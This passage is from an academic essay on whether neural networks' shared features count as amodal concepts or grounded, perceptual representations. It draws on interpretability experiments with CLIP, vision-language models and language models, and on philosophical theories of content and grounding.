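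They also tested whether one model could use another's activations. They took the English model's activations for a country in a sentence about its capital, rotated them, and inserted them into the German model in place of its activations for a different country in a German sentence. In 85% of cases, the German model became more likely to give the inserted country's capital. The rate was 98% with activations from the German model itself and about 50% with random ones. For the other four languages, the rate with rotated activations was at least 66%.

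This is strong evidence that structural similarity alone can produce representations with the same shape, and that the shared shape carries usable information. But neither model can use the other's representations without a mapping between them. Zhou and colleagues needed translated sentences to find this mapping, a rotation, and without it the English activations did worse than random ones.

Spelling seems to matter little for this shape. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) replaced each content word in a collection of children's stories with its own made-up word, the same one each time it appeared, which preserved frequencies and co-occurrences. A model trained on the altered stories matched human brain data about as well as one trained on the originals, although the test could not show that the two were equivalent.

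More alignment doesn't necessarily bring more benefit from sharing. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, trained 39 models that differed in how their tokenizers divided a fixed vocabulary between languages. When German got more tokens, English and German first reached near-complete alignment at layer 10 of 16 instead of layer 13. Facts in the two languages also depended more on the same neurons. But giving German more tokens hardly changed how much data in one language improved prediction in another.

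### Alignment and content

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if two networks converge on the same features, this would not establish what the features represent. They argue against the strong reading of the Platonic representation hypothesis, on which models are uncovering the structure of reality. They accept that the evidence supports the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

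The main objection to causal theories of representation is what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active whenever they see a dog. A simple causal theory says that the state represents dogs because dogs cause it. But one night a horse in poor light causes it too. We would like to say that the person mistook the horse for a dog. If the state represents whatever causes it, though, it represents dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, and there was no mistake. The theory also leaves open whether the state represents the dog or a later step in the causal chain, such as the light the dog reflects or the image on the retina.

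Comparing networks can't establish what their states mean. If two networks both have a state that responds to dogs and to dimly lit horses, they will align perfectly whether the state means DOG or DOG-OR-DIM-HORSE. As a practical example of this difficulty, Landau and Keren cite Gröger and colleagues' finding that larger models can look more alike by chance. But that finding seems to raise a different issue, because even a perfectly calibrated similarity score wouldn't show which meaning is correct.

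According to teleosemantic theories, associated with Ruth Millikan, a state represents what it has the function of tracking. If a state has the function of tracking dogs, its response to a horse is an error. Classical versions derive these functions from evolution, which creates a difficulty illustrated by the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. On these theories, Swampman's brain states would represent nothing because he has no evolutionary history, which neural networks also lack.

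Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first, but argues that they could acquire it as Swampman learned from success and failure. On Shea's account, learning and design can give a state a function, and the state's content depends partly on how later processes use it. Landau and Keren therefore recommend finding the internal states that carry content in a model, tracing what later components do with them, and testing how they affect the model's success or failure on a task.

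Images with "spider" written on them probably had captions about spiders, so responding to the written word counted as a success in CLIP's training. On Shea's account, CLIP's spider neuron may therefore have the function of tracking whatever people caption as spiders, and its response to the word need not be a mistake. A language model's dog feature might likewise track how people write about dogs more than dogs themselves. Knowing a feature's content would not settle its format, since "7" and "VII" represent the same number in different formats.

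### What "only" statistics leaves open

Shared features could still be concepts even if they reflect only shared statistics. People also learn from regularities, according to both Barsalou's theory and the hub-and-spoke model, so if a statistical origin disqualified a network's features, it would also disqualify most human concepts. A statistical origin doesn't settle the format of the network's features or of human concepts.

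The deflationary argument has more force as a claim about evidence. For two hypotheses about format, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{amodal}\mid E)}{P(\text{perceptual}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{amodal})}{P(E\mid\text{perceptual})}\times\frac{P(\text{amodal})}{P(\text{perceptual})}.$$

Suppose $E$ is the finding that two networks arrange items similarly. If similar statistics would produce $E$ in either format, the middle fraction is 1 and the finding does not change the odds. The experiments on copied languages limit this reasoning. Identical statistics did not reliably produce a single vehicle or shared knowledge, so similar statistics do not fully explain either one when a network has it.

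Researchers could look for more than shared statistics by extending Gaber and colleagues' method from languages to senses. They could train a model on pictures and text about an invented animal, state only in the text that it is poisonous, and then ask whether the animal in an unlabelled picture is poisonous. If facts learned from text helped the model answer such questions nearly as much as facts learned from pictures, the model would be drawing on one store of knowledge for both inputs. The controls would need to rule out that the model first names the animal and then looks up the name.

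Researchers could also train a model on pictures and text in which the same subject appears alongside different things. Spiders might appear with webs in the pictures but with ships in the text, while a few captions established that both concerned the same animal. If shared features depend on similar patterns of co-occurrence, the model should develop separate spider features for pictures and text. A single feature that played the same role in both would show that the model can identify a subject across inputs even when its surroundings differ.

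## Whether shared features work as symbols

Amodal theories require a concept to be a symbol, as well as to respond to the same subject in every medium. The symbol must have an arbitrary form, stay the same in every thought that contains it, and be able to play different roles in those thoughts.

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The Best Game in Town*, list six properties that a language of thought tends to have.

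| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts stand for a thing and for each of its features | Deleting "square" from "pink square object" leaves "pink" intact |
| Role-filler independence | Roles, and whatever fills them, keep their identity when they recombine | "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" |
| Predicate-argument structure | A predicate applied to an argument gives something true or false | "John smokes" |
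| Logical operators | Symbols such as NOT and OR combine with any content | "A or B" and "not A" lead to "B" |
| Inferential promiscuity | Representations are available for automatic inference without natural language | Reaching "B" without putting the steps into words |
| Abstract content | A symbol for a category leaves out the details | BOTTLE, with no particular shape or colour |

None of the six properties is necessary, and other formats may have some of them. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect the six to occur together, so evidence for one should raise our confidence in the others. They contrast symbols with pictures, in which the same patch represents both pink and square. They also count vectors in a similarity space as a rival format, and a network's activations look much like such vectors.

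Lupyan's reply, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* (2023), argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators fit human thought poorly. If so, a network without them could still represent things as people do. A network with all six properties might still lack amodal concepts, since each sense could have its own symbolic language, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept.

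### Arbitrary directions, ordered relations

Arbitrariness is central to the amodal symbols that Barsalou criticises, but networks seem to lack it. Language models, for example, have similar vectors for similar colours. The isomorphism criterion classes a representation as perceptual if its structure mirrors what it represents, so a space of such vectors is analogue and therefore perceptual by this criterion. If image and language models both came to mirror the structure of the world, their representations would be less like amodal symbols, which is the opposite of how the evidence is usually read.

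One reply is that a feature's direction can be arbitrary even if the relations among features are not. In the Dewey system, for example, books on spiders have the number 595.44 and books on scorpions 595.46. Spiders could have been given a different number, but scorpions would still belong nearby. Similarly, rotating all of a network's vectors together would change the direction for spiders but not the similarity between any two vectors.

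Similarity can also come from shared parts. Suppose a network represents a spider as the sum of the features ARACHNID and SPINS WEBS, and a scorpion as the sum of ARACHNID and STINGS. If the three features have directions $a$, $w$ and $s$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, the cosine similarity of the two animals is

$$\frac{(a+w)\cdot(a+s)}{\lVert a+w\rVert\,\lVert a+s\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=\frac12.$$

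The activation vectors for two animals can be similar because they share features, even if each feature is as arbitrary as a word, just as two sentences are similar if they share words. Similarity between whole activation vectors therefore does not show that the features themselves are analogue. To show that, researchers would need to find that the directions of related features are closer together than those of unrelated ones, and that later layers use this difference.

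If a concept is instead compared with the perceptual state that produced it, the answer differs between networks. CLIP's activations for written words preserve some of the words' appearance, since its activations for "xbox" are close to those for "Lightbox". The largest Gemma 3 model in Karne's study kept most of its active features when a Serbian sentence changed alphabet, so its features depend much less on the form of the input. A text-only model's colour vectors cannot preserve visual states, because the model never had any. They reflect relations among colours that the model learned from writing, so they are neither arbitrary symbols nor traces of perception.

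### Playing the role of a concept

A representation could have the right form and still not function as a concept. According to Weiskopf's *Concept empiricism and the vehicles of thought*, a brain state that plays the role of a concept must contribute to categorisation and inference, and internal causes must be able to activate it when what it represents is absent. To identify it as the vehicle of a particular thought, we would also need to show that its activity is sufficient for the thought, that no smaller state would be enough, and that it has the same content as the thought.

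Claude's features for largeness meet the first two conditions fairly well. When Claude is asked for the opposite of "small", the prompt does not contain "large", so other features must activate the largeness features, which then help produce the answer. The remaining conditions are harder to meet. A single feature was enough to control negation in some language models, but captioning a picture of a horse seemed to require many neurons in GPT-J. The disjunction problem makes the content of all these features uncertain.

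Weiskopf used the conditions to test the claim that thoughts consist entirely of perceptual representations. Convergence zones, which reactivate sensory traces, seemed to satisfy the conditions as well as the sensory areas did, so there was no basis for identifying the thought with the sensory activity alone. The same problem arises in a vision-language model. The image tokens and a later text position may both carry the content DOG, and a successful intervention on one doesn't rule out the other as part of the concept.

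### Red cubes and blue spheres

Symbols also have to combine in a way that records what belongs with what. If RED, ROUND, BLUE and SQUARE are all active, the scene might contain a red round object and a blue square one, or a blue round object and a red square one. This is the binding problem. A network that only added its features together could not solve it, because

$$(\text{red}+\text{cube})+(\text{blue}+\text{sphere})=(\text{blue}+\text{cube})+(\text{red}+\text{sphere}).$$

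Multiplication avoids the problem. If $r$, $b$, $c$ and $s$ are the vectors for red, blue, cube and sphere, then $rc^\top+bs^\top$ and $bc^\top+rs^\top$ are generally different tables of numbers. But Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that networks that bind this way do not preserve the original elements. The vector $r$ is not part of the table $rc^\top$ in the way that the word "red" is part of the phrase "red cube".

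CLIP often matches images to captions as if it only added up the concepts in each, without tracking which attribute belongs to which object. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) showed it pictures of two objects with two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped, such as "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere". CLIP chose the correct caption barely more often than chance.

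They then looked for the missing information in each encoder separately. For each kind of object, they trained a simple classifier to predict the object's attribute from the picture's embedding, and another to predict it from the caption's. Random guessing would be right 12–25% of the time. Finally, they trained a single matrix on correct and swapped captions, multiplied the caption embeddings by it, and repeated the original test.

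| Test pictures | CLIP chooses the right caption | Attribute read from picture | Attribute read from caption | Right caption after adding the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (CLEVR) | 56% | 96% | 100% | 95% |
| Animals, attributes tied to position (PUG:SPAR) | 51% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| Animals, attributes in any position (PUG:SPARE) | 50% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

Each encoder therefore contained the information, but CLIP's way of matching pictures with captions made almost no use of it. The classifiers' results should be judged against a stricter baseline than guessing, though. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders only to list the attributes in a scene, classifiers still read the right attribute 66% of the time from pictures and 85% from captions, so the result for pictures is more convincing. Classifiers could also detect a red sphere among green spheres and red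 cubes more than 80% of the time in pictures with up to 35 objects. But accuracy at reading colours from pictures fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% in crowded scenes.

The matrix helped less on ordinary photographs. It raised accuracy from 62% to 74% on SugarCrepe captions with swapped elements, and from 63% to 69% on ARO, which tests which attribute belongs to which object. Because the matrix was trained on the distinction it was meant to recover, its gains show that the information was available, but not that CLIP had a common code for it.

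The two encoders seem to encode binding differently. The classifiers for pictures and captions relied on very different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.09–0.20, which the matrix raised to 0.65–0.78. Koishigarina and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training does not require the encoders to align this information. A batch seldom contains the same caption with its attributes swapped, so a list of the objects and attributes in a picture is usually enough to find the right caption. The information the encoders share is therefore closer to such a list than to a sentence, which would also specify which attribute belongs to which object.

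### Where image encoders keep the bindings

CLIP compares captions with a single summary of the picture, and much of the binding information may disappear at that step. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much remains. If $O$ records which objects are present and $Z$ is the representation, the share of binding information is

$$\beta=1-\frac{H(O\mid Z)}{H(O)},$$

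where $H(O)$ is the uncertainty about the objects beforehand and $H(O\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty left after reading the representation.

The test pictures each contained 18 coloured shapes, which gave an initial uncertainty of 39.9 bits. The best classifier using only DINOv2's summary token left 20.6 bits of uncertainty, so $\beta$ was about 48%. Classifiers that could use all the spatial tokens, one for each patch of the picture, recovered 92%. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* likewise distinguishes information that an encoder lacks from information lost in the summary.

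The form of the information also matters. A linear classifier recovered only 14% from the summary token, and almost all of that came from knowing which colours and shapes were present. A classifier that multiplied pairs of values recovered 45%. It did only slightly worse when Huang and colleagues made it use the same weights for red whatever the shape, and the same weights for square whatever the colour. The summary therefore seems to bind colours to shapes by something like multiplication, but RED stays similar enough across combinations for one set of weights to detect it. That partly answers the objection to multiplication, though Huang and colleagues note that a model may not use the information their classifiers can recover.

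### Position as an index

Vision-language models receive all the spatial tokens, so they have access to more binding information than CLIP's matching does. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B uses this information in two stages. Some attention heads first identify the position of the object in question. Others then use that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape.

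*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) showed the same two stages by patching. Suppose the model has to name the colour of the first square in a picture of red, green and blue squares, in that order. Into this run the researchers copied the activation from the end of a prompt about the third square in a different picture, where that square was black. Patching any layer up to 19 left the answer as "red". At layers 20 to 22 the answer became "blue", the colour of the third square in the original picture, and at later layers it became "black". Layers 20 to 22 had evidently carried "third square" without any colour.

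This is good evidence of role-filler independence, since the position stays the same whatever fills it. The intervention also worked in the other direction when Assouel and colleagues swapped the position signals of two objects in the vectors that attention uses to find image patches. The model then reported the other object's colour 93–99% of the time. Cui and colleagues found similar position signals in five models from three families.

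But the signals are spatial, and they come mainly from the vision encoder. Classifiers trained to read an object's position from its own tokens also made sensible predictions for the background, in strips aligned with the objects. Such an index meets one criterion for a symbol, because it is independent of the object it picks out, but fails the other, because it mirrors the layout of the scene as a map does.

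The position signals also help to explain binding errors, since they were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes. On crowded grids of 16 such objects, Assouel and colleagues replaced the weak signals with average ones from more varied pictures. This raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% for the varied pictures. Cui and colleagues strengthened the signals in ordinary photographs and corrected up to 55% of the errors.

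Newer models make fewer binding errors but still make some. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked seven models about photographs of three to six objects of the same kind, such as a row of cars. Gemini-3.5-Flash gave the answer for another object in the group on 5.8% of questions, Qwen3-VL-Plus on 9.3%, and five smaller open models on 13.7–34.0%.

Between 77% and 85% of these errors came from a neighbouring object, which the researchers interpret as competition between neighbours. Choosing one of the other objects at random would already pick a neighbour about 60% of the time, because most groups had only three objects. The excess over chance is consistent across models, as we would expect if position signals were blurred. Such errors don't rule out symbols, because people also misassign colours and shapes when they see a crowded scene briefly.

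### Roles and fillers in text

Language models allow a purer test because researchers can use words whose meanings don't help. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B sequences such as "cup, moss, cup" and "ring, fog, ring", followed by "salt, door". The rule is ABA, so the next word should be "salt". With tokens drawn at random, the model was right 95% of the time.

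Yang and colleagues identified three groups of attention heads. The first represents each word by its role in the pattern, A or B, the second predicts which role comes next, and the third retrieves the word that has that role. To separate roles from words, they used the same third word in an ABA sequence, "cup, moss, cup", and an ABB sequence, "moss, cup, cup". Copying the activations of the relevant heads from one sequence to the other pushed the model towards the rule of the sequence they came from, although the third word was the same in both.

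Words and roles can thus vary independently. However, these roles depend only on which words in a sequence are the same. Biting and being bitten are different roles even when no word repeats, so the experiment doesn't show that Llama represents sentences about spiders and cats in this way.

Training on pictures can change how a model binds words. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on text that listed coloured shapes and assigned a label to each shape. Given a colour, the model had to produce the label of the shape with that colour. It learned to match items by their place in the list, and was perfect on lists of up to eight shapes but 37% accurate on longer ones. Further training with pictures of the shapes, then with a mixture of pictures and text, raised accuracy on longer text lists to 70%. Afterwards the model matched colours to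 shapes by content, and a shape's colour was much easier for classifiers to decode from the activation for that shape.

Buzeta and colleagues call matching by content "symbolic", whereas Assouel and colleagues use the word for indices without content. A language of thought needs something of both, because a role must be independent of its filler and the filler must remain identifiable wherever it occurs. Correct answers are not enough evidence, because the text-only model could find the label for "green" without ever forming a representation of a green circle.

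The effect also appears in larger models. In three generations of Qwen, the version trained on images relied more on content, relative to position, than the text-only version. The largest increase was in Qwen 3, where the ratio of content to position rose from 1.82 to 2.46. The versions also differed in other aspects of their training, so the small transformer is better evidence that images caused the change.

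### Which symbol properties have support

| Property | Language models | CLIP | Vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Good evidence in a few tasks | Partial | Partial |
| Role-filler independence | Good evidence for simple patterns | Weak, and not shared between encoders | Good evidence for positions, with errors in crowded scenes |
| Predicate-argument structure | Indirect | Little | Indirect |
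| Logical operators | Negation | Little | Little |
| Inferential promiscuity | Mixed | Little | Little |
| Abstract content | Strong | Strong, but mixed with spelling | Fairly strong in middle and later layers |

The best evidence for discrete constituents is still the experiment in which researchers separately changed the operation and the operand in Claude's antonym task, but it covered only one task. Evidence for predicate-argument structure is less direct. Most of the models Wu and colleagues tested could distinguish who sold the cake to whom, but this shows only that the information is present. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues require the representation itself to have this structure, since even a single unstructured node could represent the fact that John smokes.

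The direction that adds or removes negation in many sentences and languages is evidence for logical operators, but Koishigarina and colleagues cite earlier work in which CLIP's text encoder struggled with negation. The most troubling counterevidence concerns inferential promiscuity. Models that learned an invented fact in one language often could not use it in another, and a symbol in a common language of thought should not have that limitation.

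The properties do not occur together in the way the language of thought hypothesis predicts. CLIP has some of the clearest examples of abstract content but is poor at combining what it represents. The strongest evidence that roles are represented independently of content comes from a language model working on meaningless sequences, and from spatial indices that do not encode what an object is. None of these experiments follows a single feature, such as one for spiders, through both pictures and sentences while the spider's role changes from biting to being bitten.

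## How grounded cognition reads the evidence

A unit that responds to spiders in photographs, drawings and written words is compatible with grounded cognition, because convergence zones, which link traces from different senses, should contain such units. Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, makes a similar point about brain scans. Researchers typically present the spoken word "dog" and a picture of a dog, look for areas that carry information about dogs both times, and conclude that those areas contain amodal symbols. But the word and the picture could both activate visual information about how dogs move.

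The objection also applies to neural networks. The common format could be visual in CLIP's image encoder, where every input is an image, and linguistic in a language model with a vision adapter. *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI* counts a brain region as modality-invariant if the word "cat" and a picture of a cat produce similar activity there, but does not try to establish whether the information is amodal.

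### What the convergence-zone reply rules out

Appealing to convergence zones explains little if it fits every response shared across modalities or languages and rules nothing out. Grounded theorists have described convergence zones in more than one way, and different findings would count against each description.

| Claim about shared units | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| They only reactivate traces held elsewhere | They support inference even when nothing can reach those traces |
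| They hold a compressed mixture of sensory content | They carry no sensory detail, and related concepts have unrelated codes |
| They belong to perceptual and motor systems that are themselves multimodal | Damage to those systems leaves concepts unchanged, and no other route is compensating |

The first claim fits networks poorly. Claude 3.5 Haiku's shared features helped produce the opposite of "small", and activity passed forward through the layers without returning to any layer that processes pictures. So at least in this task, the features themselves did some of the conceptual processing.

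Barsalou's own view is closer to the second claim. Neurons in a convergence zone combine content from several senses and preserve some of its arrangement, which he calls multimodal compression. This fits the findings that language models have similar vectors for similar colours and that researchers could turn Gemma 3's vector for "Jupiter" into a recognisable picture. These findings are weak evidence for his view, though, because arbitrary features can also produce similar vectors.

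Brain imaging offers a sharper criterion for amodality, the absence of modality-specific effects. *Task-Dependent Recruitment of Modality-Specific and Multimodal Regions during Conceptual Processing* reports multimodal processing in parts of the parietal, temporal and prefrontal cortex, but no modality-specific effects in the anterior temporal lobe, which might therefore be amodal. A scan can miss a weak effect, so the result is only suggestive. Researchers could search a neural network for sensory detail much more thoroughly. If a shared feature carried no such detail, and its values were interchangeable between pictures and words, it would be hard to describe as compressed perception.

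Borghi and colleagues defend the third claim when they say that grounded cognition can be "multimodal all the way down". They point out that some strong versions of the theory already treated the sensorimotor cortex as multimodal. The theory is then left with a claim about overlap. Barsalou (2023) describes grounded researchers as often asking whether conceptual processing uses systems that overlap with those for perception and action. CLIP's image encoder meets this condition by design, because the network had nowhere else to store the knowledge, so finding overlap there does not support the theory.

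The overlap claim makes one risky prediction, that serious damage to a modality should generally change conceptual processing. Barsalou accepts this, but adds that researchers must first exclude compensation by other senses, by association areas and by language, which is very difficult in a patient. In a vision-language model, researchers could ablate the directions that carry visual detail, then ask written questions about how things look before any further training could repair the damage. If the answers did not change, and no other directions carried the same detail, the overlap claim would be false of that model.

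Some of the remaining disagreement is about labels. *Modal and amodal cognition* distinguishes whether a representation preserves the structure of what it represents from whether it serves one modality or several. A typical modal representation preserves structure and serves one modality, while a typical amodal one is symbolic and serves several. A code for both pictures and words that placed red near orange would preserve structure and serve several modalities. Barsalou could call it multimodal compression and Machery could call it amodal while agreeing on everything the network does.

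### What models learn from text

If concepts consist partly of sensory and motor states, a system that has only read about flowers should have an incomplete concept of a flower. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* by comparing language models' ratings of words with people's. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

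The human ratings came from two surveys. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on properties such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine their meanings are. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to, both through six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body. The surveys had 4,442 words in common. The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. The main change was to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models had generated objections that they had no body.

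Xu and colleagues compared how closely each model agreed with individual people to how closely individual people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of dimensions on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Learned from images | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
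| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Across the four models, the share falls from 16 of 28 to 4 of 24 and then 2 of 20. A lack of data probably does not explain the drop, because the sensory and motor comparisons used far fewer pairs of people, which makes a shortfall harder to detect. The difference between concrete and abstract words probably does not explain it either, since controlling for concreteness hardly changed the pattern. However, the first drop coincides with a change of survey, which also changed the participants and procedure. Comparing models with people in the same survey corrects for only part of that difference.

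A second analysis compared how people and models arrange words. Within each domain, the researchers treated a word's ratings as a vector, measured the distances between words, and correlated each model's distances with each person's. Agreement declined steadily from the non-sensorimotor to the sensory to the motor domain only for the two OpenAI models. Compared with the non-sensorimotor domain, their agreement was only 0.13 standard deviations lower in the sensory domain but 1.87 lower in the motor domain. For the Google models, it was 2.46 lower in the sensory domain and 2.24 lower in the motor domain, and those two domains did not differ significantly.

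The models that had learned from images did better, especially on dimensions related to vision. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, covers only the OpenAI models and gives their correlations with average human ratings. The correlation for vision rose from 0.27 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-4, and the correlation for how easy something is to imagine rose from 0.26 to 0.91. The correlation for actions with the foot or leg rose less, from 0.38 to 0.58. In the 2025 version, how closely a dimension was related to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

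Images may not explain GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, because the two models also differ in other ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. Vision and ease of imagining were also among GPT-3.5's weakest dimensions, so they had more room to improve. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further evidence that language models struggle with sensory and motor features, but DeepSeek-V3 learned from text alone, so images cannot be necessary for reaching GPT-4's level. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current models would do.

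Grounded theorists can explain the overall pattern. Barsalou counts what people learn from patterns in language as one of several contributors to concepts, and he does not reduce concepts to sensory and motor states. A text-only model might then have the linguistic contribution without the others, in which case it would be good at judging whether flowers are pleasant but bad at judging what people do with their hands around them.

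An amodalist can explain the gap just as easily. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement than about other things, and a model with amodal concepts would still lack facts missing from its training data. The gap concerns what the models know and how they learned it, and neither settles the format of their concepts. A more revealing experiment would train one model on detailed written descriptions of movement and another on recordings of it. If the descriptions closed the gap as well as the recordings did, missing information would explain the original models' failure without the need for a perceptual format.

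### Whether a network can re-enact perception

Grounded theories also require simulation, the partial re-enactment of perceptual and motor states. A network could have excellent knowledge of hammers without it.

A vision-language model with an ordinary adapter cannot re-enact perception in its vision encoder. The word "hammer" enters the language model directly, and no connection runs back to the encoder, so the word cannot reactivate the encoder states that a picture of a hammer produces. CLIP has the same limitation because its image and text encoders run separately.

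Re-enactment could still happen inside the language model, which processes words and visual tokens with the same layers. A word might recreate part of the state that a picture produces in those layers. Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to the bridge's name and to photographs of it, looks like an example. The name might activate a visual code, but the photograph might instead activate a verbal one.

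Researchers could test this by teaching a model a visual fact that the text never mentions. Suppose an invented tool has a red handle in every training picture, while the text describes only what the tool is for. Researchers could then check whether reading the tool's name activates the direction that responds to red in pictures, and whether ablating that direction stops the model from answering a written question about the handle's colour. They would also need to check that, after the ablation, the model could still answer questions about red things it had only read about. If it could, the ablation would have removed something specific to what the model had learned from pictures, and the case for re-enactment would be fairly strong.

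Models that also generate images have a route from words to pictures, which the adapter lacks. In some systems, the language model sends a description to a separate image generator. The generator doesn't run while the language model answers an ordinary question, so it cannot contribute to the answer. Re-enactment is more plausible if a single network predicts both words and pieces of images, since the states that produce a picture of a hammer could also become active when the network processes text about a hammer.

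A model's ability to generate pictures does not show that it uses this ability to understand text, just as someone who can draw a hammer need not picture one whenever they read the word. To test this, researchers could find the states that the model needs for drawing hammers, check whether they become active during written questions about a hammer's shape, and then ablate them. Questions about a hammer's price would be the control. If only the answers about shape got worse, the states would be contributing to those answers, rather than being just the by-product that Mahon and Caramazza describe.

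A model could re-enact movement only if it could move. In a summary of their work, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, that learn from images, language, the robot's bodily state and its movements. Researchers could test whether the word "grasp" activates the states that control grasping in such a model when the robot has no reason to move.

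A negative result in one task would not refute Barsalou, who holds that simulation is partial and varies with the task, and that even a concept's most important features are not always active. Researchers would therefore have to agree beforehand on test questions for which the theory clearly predicts simulation. If a model answered them well without re-enactment, that would show that at least one system can do so.

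### Format and reference

Re-enacting perception would not by itself connect a concept to the world. To show why, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. A network trained on millions of these recordings learns to predict the next few seconds, and turns its internal vectors back into sights, sounds and movements. It could re-enact perception in great detail, but it is trained only to predict recordings, much as a language model is initially trained to predict text. Its links between words and sensory states connect some of its representations to others, but something else must make any of them about dogs.

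Coelho Mollo and Millière call the first kind of connection sensorimotor grounding and the second referential grounding. Drawing on teleosemantic theories, they hold that an internal state refers to something in the world only if it carries information about that thing and selection or learning has given it the function of doing so. Neither condition depends on the state's format, so an amodal symbol could meet both and a rich multimodal state could meet neither.

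A text-only model can meet the first condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Most people similarly depend on others to think about enriched uranium, which they have only heard or read about. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to the later training that rewards chatbots for accurate answers. Accuracy depends on how the world is, so this training can favour internal states because they track the world. The two also suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text is sometimes enough. For example, a model trained on moves from the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, apparently because tracking the board helps to predict legal moves.

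In the 2023 version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that CLIP does not refer, although it learned from pictures. CLIP is trained to match images to captions, and they saw no obvious way for this to give its states the function of tracking things in the world. That conclusion seems too quick, because captions often describe what is in a picture. Tracking whether a picture contains a spider therefore helps CLIP choose the right caption, just as tracking the board helps the Othello model predict a move. If the Othello model's states can refer to the board, it is hard to see why CLIP's could not refer to spiders. This objection does not affect their more general claim that receiving pixels does not guarantee reference.

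Connecting a language model to a robot does not guarantee grounding either. In SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's successes and failures do not change the language model, so its states gain no new function from the robot's movements. In vision-language-action models, by contrast, training can favour states that help the robot act successfully.

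Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. The point of agreement matters more for the dispute about format because it weakens Barsalou's objection that amodal symbols are ungrounded, since a link to perception would not provide reference either.

Researchers can partly test a claim about what a feature refers to. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, recommend examining a model's mistakes as well as its successes. Suppose a model calls a crab a spider. If its spider feature was active, and switching the feature off corrects the answer, the mistake probably came from a state that wrongly indicated a spider. Researchers would still need a theory of content to establish that the state was supposed to indicate spiders and not crabs. The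 same test would work for a feature in any format.

### From networks to human minds

Knowing the format of a network's representations would not settle the format of human concepts. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar limit in the study of grammar. Language models count against the claim that nobody could learn syntax from data alone, but they do not directly challenge the argument that children need innate constraints. The models learn from written text and code instead of speech, and they receive far more words than any child. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text.

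If a model trained only on text groups colours much as people do, it is possible to learn that grouping without sight. Xu and colleagues call language models a "how-possibly" model of human cognition in this sense. The result fits the evidence from people born blind, but doesn't show that sighted people learn or store colours in the same way.

Evidence against re-enactment in networks would have the same limit. Barsalou and Kyle Simmons have argued that evolution shaped the brain's sensory and association areas to anticipate important categories such as foods, tools and agents. A network that starts from random weights has no such evolutionary history. People might reuse sensory areas to think because evolution built human thought on perception, even if a system designed to predict text doesn't need to.

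Familiar names can also lead people to assume that a network's features match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks may represent things that correspond only partly to human concepts, or not at all, because their training rewards such different kinds of success. Image and language models differ on many of the finer similarities between things. A feature labeled "spider" might group things in a way that no person would, and its format would then be weak evidence about the format of the human concept SPIDER.

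Networks may be more useful for checking what human experiments show. For example, people are slower when they switch between senses, which grounded theorists attribute to perceptual simulation and Louwerse and Connell attribute to connections between words. Researchers could train two small models on roughly the amount of language a child hears, adding pictures for one of them and keeping everything else the same. If the text-only model also performed worse when switching between senses, researchers could explain the human delay without perceptual simulation. If only the model trained with pictures did, the linguistic explanation would be much less convincing, though the experiment would still not show what kind of code that model had learned from the pictures.
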